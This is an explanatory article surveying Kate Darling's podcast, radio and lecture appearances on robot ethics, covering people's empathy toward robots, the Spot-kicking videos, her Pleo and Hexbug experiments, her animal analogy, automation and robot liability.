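# Kate Darling's podcast and media appearances on robots and AI ethics

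## Who Kate Darling is and where she has spoken

Kate Darling is a researcher in robot ethics, the study of the moral, legal and social questions robots raise. She trained in law, earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich and spent more than a decade at the MIT Media Lab. In her book *The New Breed* (2021), she argues that animals are a better comparison for robots than humans are. She now leads the Robotics, Ethics & Society research team at the Robotics and AI Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Since 2013 she has explained her ideas to the public on podcasts, on the radio and in lectures.

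### Career and present post

Darling does not build robots. She told the physicist Sean Carroll on his podcast Mindscape that the only one she had built successfully was a small solar-powered machine that charges itself and then moves a little. She came to robots through an interest in how systems shape human behavior, which first led her to law, then economics, then technology.

She earned her law degree at the University of Basel in 2008. In 2013, when the robotics site Robohub released *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling*, she was an intellectual property specialist at the Media Lab and had not yet finished her doctorate in intellectual property and law and economics. She also worked on robots as a second subject. She had written the paper "Extending Legal Rights to Social Robots" and taught a class on robot rights at Harvard Law School with the law professor Lawrence Lessig. In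 *Kate Darling*, episode 98 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, she described the class as a reading group from the very beginning of her interest in the subject, and said it would look very different if she taught it again.

She left MIT for her current employer in 2023. According to The AI Institute's *AI Institute launches ethics research* (September 26, 2023), her team planned to hold talks and workshops and to run studies and experiments on the social effects of robots, so that others could base ethical and policy decisions on data.

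This employer is easy to confuse with Boston Dynamics, the company that makes the four-legged robot Spot. Marc Raibert founded both, but they are separate organizations. He started the institute in 2022 as the Boston Dynamics AI Institute. It then became The AI Institute and is now the Robotics and AI Institute, or RAI Institute, according to a news item carried by Boston Dynamics. A trade podcast that interviewed Darling in October 2023 still called it the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, although the institute had not used that name when it announced her appointment a month earlier. The two organizations work together on some projects, including one to train the humanoid robot Atlas, which they announced in Boston Dynamics' *Partnership will focus on using reinforcement learning to build dynamic and generalizable* (2025).

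The carmaker Hyundai used to back both Boston Dynamics and the institute. It took control of Boston Dynamics in 2021 and put more than $400 million into starting the institute. In July 2026, Hyundai moved to buy the last 9.65 percent of Boston Dynamics from the Japanese group SoftBank, as Nam reported in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (2026). In November, SoftBank completed its purchase of the institute from Hyundai, according to Le Fil Robotique's *SoftBank rachète le Robotics and AI Institute de Marc Raibert* (2026), which summarizes a story in The Robot Report. Nobody has said publicly whether the institute will keep its independence or its research priorities under SoftBank.

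This history affects how to read her comments on Boston Dynamics. Until September 2023, she spoke about its robots as a university researcher. Since then, she has worked for the company founder's institute, which is also a research partner of the company.

### The appearances

In 2013, Darling spoke on the Robohub podcast, whose audience already followed robotics. She asked whether people might want to legally protect certain robots because they are attached to them, as they do with some animals whatever the animals' mental capacities. She also described a workshop at which people who had played with toy dinosaurs balked at destroying them.

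By the late 2010s she was speaking to much broader audiences. For Hidden Brain's *Could You Kill A Robot*, Shankar Vedantam interviewed her before about 200 people at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, with one of her toy dinosaurs on stage. After they named it Samantha, Vedantam brought out a hammer he had borrowed from the hotel and asked whether she would destroy it. She refused, joking that she only makes other people do that. The live taping let her produce the reaction in the room instead of only describing it. Her conversation with Carroll on Mindscape came later. She was expecting a child and had three toy dinosaurs at the time of the Aspen interview, and was a mother with four of them by the time she spoke to Carroll. He kept asking which studies supported her stories, and she answered carefully, telling him that the workshop was "not science".

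Lex Fridman, who was then working mainly on autonomous vehicles, released episode 98 of his podcast in 2020 but had recorded it before the pandemic. He disagreed with Darling more than most hosts have. Fridman sees no fundamental philosophical difference between a robot and a human with the same capabilities, and he could imagine a civil rights movement for robots. Darling said she was playing devil's advocate in at least one of her arguments. A line from the episode can therefore be his view, her view, or a view she was only trying out.

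*The New Breed* came out in April 2021 and led to a round of interviews. The headline of Zoë Corbyn's interview, which the Media Lab lists as *AI ethicist Kate Darling*, claims that robots can be our partners. The radio program Science Friday discussed the book's argument in a 17-minute segment titled "Why Oxen Were The Original Robots"; an undated segment, twice as long, covered why people want to protect some robots and destroy others. Some months after publication, Darling appeared on StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries*, where the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the comedian Negin Farsad asked her listeners' questions about habitats on Mars, robots that mate and robots at war. She answered with good humor, said "It's not up to the machines," and kept bringing the discussion back to what people choose to build.

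Darling spoke with Fridman for a second time in October 2022, in episode 329 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, titled *Kate Darling*. It is the fullest record of her spoken views. The episode has sixteen chapters, the last of which starts just under three hours in. Its topics include the definition of a robot, privacy, automation, and LaMDA, a Google language model that one of the company's engineers had called sentient. More than half an hour is about MIT and Jeffrey Epstein. The length also gave her time to discuss individual cases of bad design in detail, such as a supermarket robot called Marty.

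The trade podcast of October 25, 2023, which accompanies Oitzman's *Kate Darling on the future of robotics and AI ethics* (2023), introduced her to the robotics industry in her new post. Her most recent major appearance was the spring Wilson Lecture at Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy. Duke Sanford's *Wilson Lecture* (2026) is dated February 12, 2026, so she gave the talk on or shortly before that day. She told the audience that she does not usually speak at universities these days. According to Duke Sanford, she showed videos of Spot, let students handle one of her dinosaurs, and then took questions from David Hoffman, a professor of cybersecurity policy. In this setting she turned to law, and under Hoffman's questioning she called for regulation of AI companions more flatly than she tends to speak about anything else.

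### Treating a machine as alive while knowing better

Everything she has said in these venues builds on the observation that people treat robots as living things while knowing that they are machines. She told Fridman in 2020 that people do this subconsciously, and she told Carroll, "They don't feel anything, but we feel for them."

Darling first noticed this in herself after buying a Pleo, a toy baby dinosaur about the size of a small dog, in 2007. She was a law student and bought it because she admired the engineering. The toy has motors, touch sensors, microphones and an infrared camera in its snout. If it walks to the edge of a table, it measures the drop and backs away. It goes through phases of life, and its behavior is supposed to develop according to how its owner treats it. A tilt sensor detects when it is upside down and triggers a show of distress, with crying. Darling thought this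 was wonderful and would tell friends to hold the dinosaur up by the tail. When one of them held it there for a long time, it bothered her, so she asked him to put it down and petted it to stop the crying. She told Carroll that she knew exactly how the toy worked but still felt compelled to be kind to it.

Pleo is a *social robot*, meaning that its makers intended it to interact with people through social cues such as voice, gaze, movement or touch. The cues don't have to be human. Darling's favorite example in the 2022 Fridman episode is that *Star Wars* audiences prefer R2-D2, which she calls "a trash can on wheels" that beeps, to the humanoid C-3PO. She is less definite about the word "robot". Roboticists usually mean a physical machine that senses its surroundings, makes a decision and acts on it. She thinks this is a good technical definition, except that a smartphone can do all of this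 and hardly any roboticist would call it a robot. She added that vending machines used to be called robots but no longer are.

Darling's reaction to her friend's treatment of the dinosaur was an example of *anthropomorphism*, the tendency to project human traits, feelings or intentions onto things that are not human. People do this with more than robots. She told Carroll that they see guilt in a dog's face, and boredom in a zoo monkey's yawn when the monkey is showing off its teeth. At Duke she also mentioned teddy bears and smiley faces on paper.

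The Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, is her standard example because nobody designed it to be loved. It has no face and does nothing but move around the floor, yet people name it, feel bad for it when it gets stuck, and ask to have the same one back after a repair. Darling named hers too. On Mindscape, she told Carroll that people at iRobot, the manufacturer, had said most owners name their Roombas, but she gave no percentage. They had also told her about a customer who wanted "Meryl Sweep" fixed and would not take a replacement. This is a company's impression of its customers, and those who write in about a beloved vacuum cleaner are presumably the most attached, so the account shows that the habit exists but is weak evidence for how common it is.

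On Hidden Brain, Darling said companies had told her that a nameplate reading "Betsy" on a hospital delivery robot makes staff more forgiving, so they say Betsy made a mistake instead of cursing a stupid machine. She acknowledged, "I don't have any data on this."

There is better evidence that the response persists even when people know the facts. Darling likes to cite an experiment by Clifford Nass, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and his colleagues. Their subjects did a task on a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered the rating on the same computer were less critical than those who used a different one, as if they did not want to hurt its feelings. At Duke she described a study in which children learned about social robots. Explaining the mechanics did not change how much the children trusted the robot, but lessons on ethics and society, which covered the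 incentives behind such products, changed it slightly.

Darling thinks robots affect people more strongly than computers do partly because of how they move. She told Carroll that people detect autonomous, animal-like motion faster than other kinds, and that robots move this way. She presented the faster detection as well established and attributed the explanation, that our ancestors had to spot predators, to evolutionary psychologists.

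The other part is *embodiment*, which means having a body that moves in a person's physical space, as a robot does and a chatbot does not. Darling accepts that people can also get attached to things on a screen. In the video game *Portal*, she pointed out, the player has to incinerate a plain cube that has come along through a level, and many players sacrificed themselves rather than burn it. Physical presence strengthens this response. In the 2020 Fridman episode, she said that a lot of research shows people treat a thing in their own space "much more viscerally" than a thing on a screen, and that reassurance about violent video games may therefore not carry over to violence against robots. She referred to this research only in general terms, both there and on Mindscape, although much of her case for treating robots as a separate problem depends on it.

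People can respond strongly to a robot by disliking it. Marty, a robot about six feet tall, roams the aisles of Stop & Shop supermarkets looking for spills. Daniella DiPaola, a student at MIT, noticed that people in her circles kept complaining about it online, so she did what Darling called a "quick and dirty" analysis of Twitter posts. Negative mentions peaked when the chain threw the robots a birthday party with free cake. In an online poll that followed, people complained more about a creepy machine that watched them and got in the way than about lost jobs. Darling said Marty does not look at people, but somebody had stuck two large googly eyes on it. She compared it to Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft's software. Nass thought people hated Clippy because they saw it as a social agent and it then behaved rudely. Darling and DiPaola planned a study in supermarkets, but the pandemic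 stopped it, so the comparison remains a hypothesis. Darling told The Robot Report's podcast in 2023 that her own children love Marty.

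## Kicking robots: what she said about Boston Dynamics and violence toward machines

### The Spot and Atlas videos

In February 2015 Boston Dynamics, then owned by Google, released a video of Spot, a 160-pound robot that could climb stairs and cross rough ground. In the video, several employees kick Spot in the side, and it catches its balance. They smile gleefully as they do it, according to CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015). Legged robots usually fall over when kicked, and the engineers wanted to show that Spot did not.

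Many viewers reacted as if they had watched someone hurt a dog. The animal rights organization PETA said that it dealt with real animal abuse every day and would not lose sleep over Spot. It added that "most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate", as quoted in MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature*.

In February 2016 the company released a similar video, in which a man hits and pushes Atlas with a hockey stick. Kuster et al. discuss the two videos together in *I saw it on YouTube*, and date both to 2015. They write that the videos went viral and outraged viewers.

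CNN asked academics whether kicking Spot was cruel. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, answered, "The only way it's unethical is if the robot could feel pain." As a roboticist, he found the test impressive, but he cautioned that many philosophers have thought animals were clockwork and that we must be kind to them anyway. Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?* (2015) reprinted his remarks. CNN also quoted the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who noted this on his website in *Quoted on CNN about "Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?"* (2015).

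### What Darling said about the company

"We have to figure out what happens to us if we kick the robots," Darling told an audience at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2017. She said the problem was not that robots would learn to kick and then kick us. This talk was separate from the Hidden Brain taping, but probably on the same day. MPR News' *What your interactions with robots say about your character* (2017) dates the taping to Thursday, June 29, and the article on the Media Lab's site also puts her talk on a Thursday. Near the end of the talk, a small robot rolled on stage to warn her that she had five minutes left. The audience cooed at it, and Darling knelt and patted its head.

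When Lex Fridman asked Kate Darling on his podcast in 2020 which real robots had impressed her, she named Pleo and the Boston Dynamics machines, which she called "impressive feats of engineering". She used to watch the company's videos with some suspicion, because they were product videos and she couldn't tell how many takes each one had needed, but she came away from a visit there very impressed. She also thought it was hard for anyone to watch Spot move without feeling that it has agency.

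In their second conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in 2022, Fridman suggested that Boston Dynamics knows its videos unsettle people and has fun with it. "I think they became aware," Darling replied. She said the engineers were at first absorbed in the problem of locomotion, and the videos were a labor of love. Marc Raibert, the former chief executive, made many of them himself and was so particular about their honesty that he would not allow a slope that gave the robot an advantage. The company realized that something else was going on only when the videos went viral, and she was unsure how seriously it took this at first. By 2022, she said, it took the matter very seriously because police forces had started using Spot and the reaction to "robot dogs" had become a public relations nightmare. She gave this friendly account about a year before she went to work at Raibert's institute.

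### The argument

Darling is concerned about kicking robots because people respond to lifelike robots as if they were alive. Someone who gets used to being violent toward them may become more violent toward people or animals, or care less about violence when they see it. If so, there is a reason to put some limits on violence toward robots, even though the robots feel nothing.

Limits of this kind are a form of *indirect protection*, which protects a thing because of how its treatment affects people, without assuming that the thing can be harmed. Immanuel Kant made this kind of argument for kindness to animals in the eighteenth century. He thought that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hardened toward other people too.

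Darling agrees with Sharkey about the robots, so his point about pain doesn't settle the matter. She told Fridman that they were "not even as smart as insects", and she hesitated to use the word "abuse" because a robot has no inner mind to abuse. She worries about the person doing the kicking. Sharkey's remark about clockwork animals suggests that he also saw merit in this concern.

Darling asserts only one part of the argument outright, that people respond to robots as if they were alive. She is much more careful about whether violence toward robots carries over to living things. When Vedantam introduced her on Hidden Brain as saying that the way we treat robots may have implications for the way we treat other people, she answered, "It might. We don't know but it might." MPR News dropped this caveat in its summary of the episode and wrote that her research shows such implications. Her case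 for limits also depends on the evidence. She told Vedantam that if kicking a robot dog turned out to make people more likely to kick a real one, that might be an argument for legal protection, and she called the whole idea "a little bit of a provocation".

Her question about the robot dog and the real dog expresses the *desensitization hypothesis*, that violence toward lifelike robots makes people crueler to people or animals. She regularly contrasts it with the *outlet hypothesis*, that violence toward robots releases aggression that would otherwise harm living beings. Playing devil's advocate for the outlet hypothesis in 2020, she told Fridman that it might be great for someone with abusive tendencies to have a robot to scream at, because then they don't scream at a person. Or perhaps, she said, borrowing a friend's phrase, screaming at the robot "trains their cruelty muscles".

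The effect of robots on human behavior matters most for sex robots that look like children. On Hidden Brain, Darling said these robots could be a useful therapeutic outlet that prevents real abuse or could normalize it, but "we literally have no idea" which is true. She added that nobody can research the question in the United States.

### Do people really hesitate to hurt robots?

Many stories support the claim that people respond this way. Darling likes one from a 2007 newspaper article about a military robot, shaped like a stick insect, that cleared landmines by stepping on them and lost a leg each time. The colonel in charge called off the test because he found it inhumane to watch the robot drag itself along on its remaining legs. After hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, was found beheaded in a Philadelphia park in 2015, she pointed to the thousands of people who had expressed sympathy for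 it, some by apologizing to the robot directly.

The workshop she described to Robohub, Vedantam and Carroll took place at Lift, a conference in Geneva, in 2013. She ran it with a friend, Hannes Gassert. They gave five Pleos to groups of participants, who named them, played with them and held a fashion contest for them. After about an hour, Darling and Gassert brought out a hammer, a hatchet and other tools and told the groups to torture and kill the dinosaurs. The participants refused even to hit them. The organizers then said that a group could save its own dinosaur by hitting another group's with the hammer. One woman stood over a Pleo and tried to hit it, but ended up petting it. Finally, the organizers threatened to destroy all the dinosaurs unless someone took a hatchet to one, and one participant did.

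Darling concedes that this was a "nonscientific setting"; the toys cost too much for an experiment with a hundred participants. There was no comparison group, and the participants had reasons other than compassion to refuse, since the toys were expensive, other people were watching, and the organizers had just spent an hour encouraging everyone to treat the dinosaurs as characters. Darling gave a similar reason when Vedantam offered her the hammer in Aspen. She said she already knew the results of the research, so smashing the dinosaur "would say something about me as a person".

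People can also behave quite differently when told what to do. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an experimenter tells participants to give a learner stronger and stronger electric shocks. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues repeated it with a robot as the learner, and every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, according to *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* So the refusals in Geneva may depend a good deal on the hour of play before them.

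Darling's controlled study is smaller in scale and much more informative. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (2015), Darling, Nandy and Breazeal asked 101 people to use a mallet to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect. They randomly assigned each person a Hexbug that moved or one that stayed still. Some people got no story about the robot. Others read that it was called Frank, was friendly but easily distracted, and liked the color red. A third group read about an unnamed object that had been around the lab for months, had got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since. The researchers timed how long each person waited to strike after the instruction ended. They recorded a refusal as a wait one second longer than the longest one measured.

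People waited 5.4 seconds on average before hitting Frank and 6.1 seconds before hitting the robot that had escaped, against 3.5 seconds when there was no story. These differences only just reached statistical significance. Nearly all of the effect came from the robots that stayed still:

| | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Moving Hexbug | 5.05 seconds | 4.44 seconds |
| Still Hexbug | 6.45 seconds | 2.58 seconds |

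Movement by itself made no significant difference. This is awkward for Darling, who usually gives lifelike movement as a main reason people treat robots as living things. Possible explanations in the paper are that some participants disliked insects and that the toy's simple movements fell short of what the stories had led people to expect.

The result she cites most often is about empathy. After the experiment, participants filled in a standard questionnaire that includes a scale for "empathic concern", the tendency to feel compassion for others. Those in the upper half of the scale had waited 6.4 seconds and those in the lower half 3.6 seconds, a much more reliable difference than the one for stories. Scores on two other scales, for getting absorbed in fiction and for feeling distressed when others suffer, made no significant difference. Darling and colleagues concluded that people hesitated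 at least partly out of empathy, and not just because they were reluctant to break something valuable.

The study links a trait that people already had to how quickly they obeyed an instruction. Nobody measured how the participants treated people or animals afterwards, so the study does not show that hitting robots changes anyone. Darling has kept to this limit in public. She told Vedantam that there was "some indication that we can measure people's empathy using robots". The first-person BBC Science Focus column *Robots are already with us* is evidently hers, since the writer describes the 2015 study as work with "my colleagues". In it she writes that a link between empathy and feelings about robots leaves open "whether beating up robots makes people more violent".

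Later experiments by the Dutch researcher Marieke Wieringa and her colleagues give better evidence about what makes people hesitate. Participants were asked to shake a robot violently, which sometimes did nothing and sometimes made pitiful sounds and gave other signs that people associate with pain. In one test, they could shorten a boring task by shaking the robot for longer. Radboud University's announcement, *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, reports that most people had no problem shaking a silent robot but chose the boring task once it started to make the sounds. The announcement gives no sample sizes, but the result narrows Darling's claim, because a robot that showed no signs of pain got little sympathy, even from people who were holding it. Viewers were upset to see Spot kicked although it does not cry out, but they were watching somebody else do it.

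People take violence toward a robot as a sign of bad character. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, with 429 and 677 people, who read about a robot called George and its caretaker, Dr. Richardson. In one version Richardson oils the robot's circuits, and in another he stabs its sensors with a scalpel. Readers of the stabbing version thought George more capable of feeling pain and Richardson less kind and helpful toward others. Describing George as able to detect and simulate emotions made no detectable difference. People could be wrong to judge character this way, and Wieringa and colleagues say there is little evidence that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty toward living beings.

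### Does violence toward robots change people?

Darling usually compares violence toward robots to violence in video games. She told Fridman that research on violent games is difficult and has been inconclusive, but that society seems to have decided people can compartmentalize. In the column she notes that playing *Grand Theft Auto* doesn't make her try to run people over in the parking lot at work. She thinks violence toward robots might turn out to be just as harmless, and insists only on asking the question again, because people respond more strongly to something in their physical space.

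No experiment seems to have tested directly whether hitting robots makes people crueler. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) is the nearest causal test, with two experiments and 4,171 participants in total. Participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a bot and others that it was a human, but every partner was a computer program. Everyone then played with a new, human partner. In the first experiment, the odds of cooperating with this new partner were about half as high among participants who had been told their first partner was a bot.

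This is evidence against the idea that people keep their dealings with machines separate from their dealings with other people. It is weaker evidence for desensitization, because the bots were software without bodies, nobody attacked them, and declining to cooperate in a game is much milder than cruelty. The drop in cooperation also remained after Harrell and Traeger controlled for how participants had behaved in the first game. Dealing with a bot therefore seems to have lowered cooperation even when the person had not treated it badly, whereas Darling's question is about the effects of treating a machine badly. People also cooperated more with the next human after a partner, bot or supposed human, that returned their cooperation, and less after one that always betrayed them.

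The evidence for the outlet hypothesis is weaker than Darling's even-handed presentation suggests. Psychologists have long tested whether venting anger reduces it. *If it doesn't have a soul, it doesn't hurt?*, a paper on bullying and conversational AI, reports that studies have consistently failed to support the idea, and that acting out aggression tends to increase it, even when the target is only symbolic. Designers have still tried to make objects for venting. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* describes a cushion by the researcher Luria that vibrates when the user pokes it with sharp tools, and shakes harder with each one until they all fall out. Luria has also proposed a humanlike bust that reacts with pain when people throw knives at it, on the theory that a target that responds brings more relief than a pillow. If the research on venting applies to robots, using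 such objects would be practice for aggression. But most of that research did not involve robots, and it can't rule out that some people benefit.

Some people are also sceptical more generally that behaviour toward machines carries over to people. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* argues that insulting an AI assistant would be a problem if it hurt someone else or led users to treat real people the same way, but says it is unclear whether it affects how users treat people. This is a fair position on the existing evidence, and close to Darling's own.

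Darling is less cautious about kindness toward robots. When Fridman suggested in 2020 that people could practice empathy on robots, she agreed. She thinks empathy is a muscle that people can train, not "a zero sum game", so she rejects the objection that it should go to humans and animals, who actually experience the world, instead of machines. Yet she says nobody knows whether being cruel to robots makes people crueler. Both claims depend on habits carrying over from robots to living beings, so it would be odd if only kindness carried over, and she gave Fridman no separate evidence that it does.

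Some recent experiments, however, suggest that warm feelings toward a robot might make people treat each other worse. Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, reports on a series in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* about robots and virtual assistants that display emotional intelligence. People tend to see such machines as more humanlike, and the researchers found that people may then see other humans as less human and be more willing to mistreat them. Darling's claim remains possible, because the experiments concern how humanlike a machine seems and did not test whether being kind to one over a long period makes a person kinder.

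### Children, and being kind without proof

Any limits will probably apply to children first. Darling told Fridman that society restricts violent games for children as a precaution, without much evidence, and could do the same with robots while letting adults do what they want. She acknowledges that her evidence about children is anecdotal. One father complained in a blog post that Amazon's Echo was making his child rude because it doesn't require "please" or "thank you". A mother wrote in *The New York Times* that her autistic son had learned to speak more clearly because Apple's assistant Siri understood him so badly. Amazon and Google later added optional features that encourage children to be polite.

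In the BBC Science Focus column, Darling says it seems reasonable to keep robot abuse away from impressionable children until there is more research. She says the Kantian argument is good only if enough evidence supports it, and that there is less reason for concern if cruelty to robots doesn't make people crueler.

She then turns to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who draws on virtue ethics, the study of good character. Vallor argues that people who spend most of their free time torturing robots are not living well, because doing so develops none of the traits that make for a good human life. Her argument applies even if they never harm a living being, so it does not depend on the missing experiments. It is a better basis for personal advice than for a law, since plenty of legal pastimes develop no virtues either. Darling uses it as advice, writing that mistreating a robot is much better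 than mistreating a living being, "but why do it at all?"

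## Why she compares robots with animals

Darling's comparison of robots with animals goes beyond Kant's argument about cruelty. She proposes that people compare robots with domesticated animals, rather than with humans, when deciding how to use and regulate them. This *animal analogy* is the main idea of her book *The New Breed*. She told Max Kozlov, who interviewed her about the book for *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, that for a decade she had noticed everyone, from roboticists to guests at garden parties, comparing robots with people. The comparison never made much sense to her, because artificial intelligence works so differently from human intelligence.

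### Oxen, pigeons, ferrets and dolphins

Darling argues that people domesticated animals because animals could do things that people could not. Oxen pulled plows, and horses let people travel in new ways. In Freethink's *Meet MIT's Kate Darling*, she calls the horse-drawn carriage the original semi-autonomous vehicle. Pigeons carried mail for thousands of years and later took aerial photographs. The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to use them to guide missiles, but the project never went into service.

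In 2022 she gave Fridman some odder examples. Ferrets pull electrical wire through pipes too narrow for a person, and she thought somebody had used them this way for Princess Diana's wedding. The US Navy began training dolphins in the 1960s or 1970s to look for mines and lost equipment, because no machine could match their echolocation. She said the United States has spent a lot of money on robots to take over the mine detection, but it still has the dolphins.

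Like animals, robots can lift, sense and reach what people can't, but fail at things people find easy, so Darling thinks it is a mistake to ask when they will catch up with humans. In a WIRED article that MIT News quotes, she denied that they were "less-developed versions of us". She wants people to build machines that supplement human skills instead of copying them. She repeated this throughout her 2021 launch interviews, including Corbyn's for The Guardian and KERA's radio conversation *When Your New Family Member Is A Robot* (2021).

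She admits that the comparison has limits. In the introduction to *The New Breed* she writes that animals can feel, while robots suffer "no differently than a kitchen blender". A dog can learn to fetch a ball but not to vacuum a floor, yet it copes with the unexpected better than any machine. She told WIRED that robots, unlike animals, are made by corporations and can pass on their owners' secrets. In 2022 she added that the analogy "gets trickier with the language stuff". This limit matters more now than it did then, because AI systems write, program and hold conversations much as people do.

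The history of working animals is also less reassuring than she suggests. An ox helped the farmer who owned it, but it did digging that several people with hoes would otherwise have done, and tractors later replaced the ox. The analogy is good evidence that a useful helper need not resemble its user, but much weaker evidence about whether employers will buy robots to help their workers or replace them. Darling, who told InsideHook "It's humans versus humans," regards this as a choice.

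### Jobs

In 2020, when the presidential candidate Andrew Yang was warning about automation, Darling told Fridman that she did not see robots taking all the jobs in the next 20 years. She objected to Bill Gates's suggestion to tax robots that take people's jobs, because it seemed to assume that one robot replaces one worker.

She went further in Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), saying that robots "can't completely take over anyone's job". Her example was Elon Musk's attempt to automate Tesla's car factory, after which he tweeted that humans were underrated. If a screw falls on the floor of an assembly line, a person picks it up, but a robot can't deal with it.

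By 2022 she was predicting that robots would take over tasks but not most jobs, and that there would be more jobs overall. In mining, she said, workers who once did dangerous work underground can now supervise autonomous trucks from air-conditioned stations. She called this a much better job but said the mines employ fewer people. She also warned that it is easy to take the bird's-eye view and ignore "the rubble on the ground". The mining example supports her claim that automation can improve work but counts against her claim that it adds jobs, for which she gave Fridman no figures.

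Her 2020 forecast, which runs until about 2040, is safe because few people expect robots to take every job. The 2021 claim is bolder, and driverless taxis are already a problem for it. In *Humans and Robots*, an extract from her book, Darling describes asking a chauffeur what he thought of self-driving cars. He had trained for a year, learning first aid and how to protect passengers from attack, and he asked her, "Can a robot car do CPR?" It can't, but people in several American cities now ride in cars without a driver. A machine can displace a worker without doing everything the worker does, as long as customers will go without the rest.

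### Self-driving cars

Darling told Fridman in 2022 that robot cars were great at predictable driving and could react faster and more precisely than a person. But a "long tail" of unexpected events kept them off most roads. A car might mistake a sunset for a traffic light or meet a horse and carriage on the highway, situations a human understands immediately. She expected the technology to arrive eventually. She said that combining the skills of person and car would in theory be the most powerful approach, but nobody had worked out how to hand control from one to the other.

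Waymo, which then had driverless cars in Arizona, was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. The cars still have trouble with rare events. On November 11, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept running on city streets.

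Most drivers know what it means when police cars block the road, so this is the kind of failure Darling described. But it has restricted the service without putting a human back behind the wheel. Waymo also avoided the handoff problem by having no driver in the car to take over, an approach Darling did not discuss. Fridman told her that when a Waymo car got stuck, it pulled over and waited for somebody to come and drive it.

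### Humanoid robots and Marty

Darling is happy for artists and entertainers to build humanoid robots and sees scientific value in them, but she thinks the human shape is a poor choice for most practical work. One of the two main arguments for it is that people relate best to machines that look like themselves. She answers that animators have known for a century how to put emotion into a blob or a lamp. People do seem to want some familiar features, though. Evan Selinger, who interviewed her for *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots* (2021), reminded her of Digit, a robot that carries boxes. Its makers gave it no head because it didn't need one, and people found it unsettling.

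The other argument for humanoid robots is that the world has stairs, doorknobs and narrow passages, which suit human bodies. Darling replied on Science Friday that the world suits only "able-bodied humans of a certain height". If builders made room for wheelchairs and strollers, robots could get around on wheels, which are much cheaper and simpler than legs. She was still making this point at Duke Sanford in 2026, where she said that people rush to help a stranded delivery robot but overlook the inaccessible sidewalk that stranded it.

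Fridman accepted the goal but objected that most of the world is still built for human bodies and that no single company can change that. He said self-driving would also be much easier if cities rebuilt their roads for it, but that a lot of people, many of them politicians, would have to cooperate. He also said Tesla's engineers were working seriously on making a humanoid cheap. Darling granted that a spaceship or a submarine might need a humanoid, because nobody can easily redesign one. She was less convinced about factories, which have already changed their layout for other robots. For everything else, she thought accessible infrastructure would bring far more benefit in the long run. It would also help people in wheelchairs, even if the robots never come. Fridman's point is stronger in the short run, particularly in private homes, whose owners are unlikely to take out the stairs for a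 robot.

Companies have gone ahead with humanoids despite her advice. Darling speculated in 2022 that Boston Dynamics had never intended Atlas to be a commercial success, but in 2024 the company replaced it with an electric model for workplaces. Freethink reports that the startup 1X Technologies is sending humanoids into homes to do chores and provide companionship. These ventures don't show that a humanoid does chores better or more cheaply than a robot on wheels.

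A robot can be too humanlike even without arms and legs. Darling told Selinger that the makers of Marty, the supermarket robot with googly eyes, had designed it to scan shelves and take inventory as well, since a robot that only finds spills isn't worth its price. After about two years, the stores still did not have this function. She blamed the designers for focusing on getting Marty to work without considering how people would react to it.

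Humanlike features can also bring in prejudices that a different design would avoid. Darling asked whether Sophia, a humanoid with a woman's face, reinforced an unrealistic standard of beauty, and why it was white. She also rolled her eyes at the "sexy nurse names" Roxy and Lola, which somebody had given to two hospital delivery robots that looked like boxes on wheels. She didn't object to the robots' design or to giving them names.

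### Who is responsible when a robot does harm

The animal analogy is most useful to Darling as a lawyer. Some of the oldest known laws, written on clay tablets, hold people responsible when an ox wanders into the street and gores somebody. Medieval courts sometimes held the animal responsible instead. WIRED recounts that they gave pigs defense attorneys and juries, and that officials went into the countryside to shout a summons to the insects.

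Darling sees the same mistake in proposals to hold robots accountable. In 2016, a committee of the European Parliament suggested a legal status that would make robots, not their creators, liable for harm, according to InsideHook. More than 250 scientists and other experts opposed giving robots legal personality, according to The MIT Press Reader's *2020*. Darling told Selinger that blaming a runaway robot is as absurd as blaming a tiger that a negligent zookeeper let escape.

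She was a little more open to the idea in 2013, when an audience member at her Berkman Center talk at Harvard asked whether the law should put a harmful trading algorithm to death. According to Zuckerman, in *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, she suggested that the social contract might allow people to take revenge by destroying a robot they think has wronged them.

Modern law on animals is clearer. In *Are robots like animals?* (2019), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher explains that legal systems usually make owners pay for harm their animals cause. Under strict liability, owners pay even if they weren't at fault, and under negligence, only if they failed to take proper care. Either way, the owner of a horse that runs wild through a market can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody can fully control a horse, and a company couldn't use the same argument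 about its robot.

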